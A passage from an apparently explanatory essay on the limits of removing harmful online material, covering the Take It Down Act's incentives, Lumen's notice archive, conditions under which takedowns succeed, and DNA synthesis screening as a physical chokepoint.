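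Penalties for slow removal make these mistakes more likely. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and gives the uploader no right to a counter-notice. Suppose a platform earns $5 by keeping a disputed picture online and expects to pay the $53,088 penalty for one in every 100 valid requests it refuses (the $5 and the one in 100 are invented). Refusing a valid request then costs it about $531 on average, so it makes more money by removing the picture whenever the request has more than about a 1% chance of being valid. Digital-rights groups worry about the act's effect on free expression, privacy and due process, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* (2026). A victim might reasonably reply that a platform can restore an innocent picture, but nobody can undo the time an intimate one spent online.

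Outsiders can catch wrongful removals only if they can see what companies remove. Lumen, a project at Harvard University, collects removal notices that Google and other companies pass on, and Urban and her colleagues could not have done their study without it. But a notice has to identify the material, usually by its address. Google's search results sometimes link to the notice behind a missing result, so a person who followed the link could find the address that Google had hidden. Copyright owners complained that Lumen was a directory of pirated files. Lumen now hides full addresses from casual visitors, who can request them for one notice at a time.

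This compromise may be good enough for films, but a public list of the most dangerous biology documents would be much like the leaked Australian blocklist. For such material, an independent reviewer could check the removals in private and publish only how many there were and how many were mistakes.

### When removal works

Removal is most likely to work when few independent hosts hold the material, because any of them may refuse. It also depends on hosts and governments agreeing that the material should go. Hardly any country defends images of child sexual abuse, so competing companies share digital fingerprints of them. Even so, platforms send tens of millions of reports a year to the American clearing house for such material, which shows that matching finds many copies but also that people keep uploading them. Hosts and governments agree much less about gun files or a paper on a virus,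 so a publisher whose host deletes one can often find another host that thinks it should stay up.

Hosts also need to be able to recognise the material. Software can compare a photograph or a genetic sequence with known copies, although people can alter it. Software cannot easily recognise a method described in new words, as in the rewrite of Claude Code, so an expert would have to judge it. Such experts are rare, and asking them to review every doubtful page would show more people where the dangerous pages are.

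Removal is also most likely to succeed early, before the first few copies multiply. Facebook's best chance of containing the Christchurch video came before the link appeared on 8chan, when the video had a few thousand views at most and nobody had reported it. A one-hour removal deadline is of little use in that period. People who upload risky material can protect themselves better by having someone check it first.

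When takedowns fail, it may still be possible to control a physical step needed to use the information. The smallpox genome has been online since the 1990s and nobody can recall it, but the sequence is harmless until someone makes the virus. Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies, as the scientists who rebuilt horsepox did. In 2006 *The Guardian* showed how weak the controls on such orders were by having a short piece of smallpox DNA, slightly altered for safety, delivered to a house in London. Many companies now check the sequence and the customer. An order also requires a name, a payment and an address, so a suspicious order can lead to an investigation, while a failed search for a deleted file usually does not.

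Makers of 3D printers have to tell gun parts from ordinary brackets. DNA companies have an easier task, because long stretches of a dangerous virus's genome seldom appear in harmless orders. But a determined attacker can still get through if some companies do not check. Suppose nine out of ten companies screen every order perfectly. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 90% chance of being refused, but one who knows which company does not screen will get the DNA at the first attempt. Getting the tenth company to screen would matter more than improving the other nine. Benchtop machines that make DNA weaken the control further unless manufacturers build in screening before selling them, because their owners need not order from a company.
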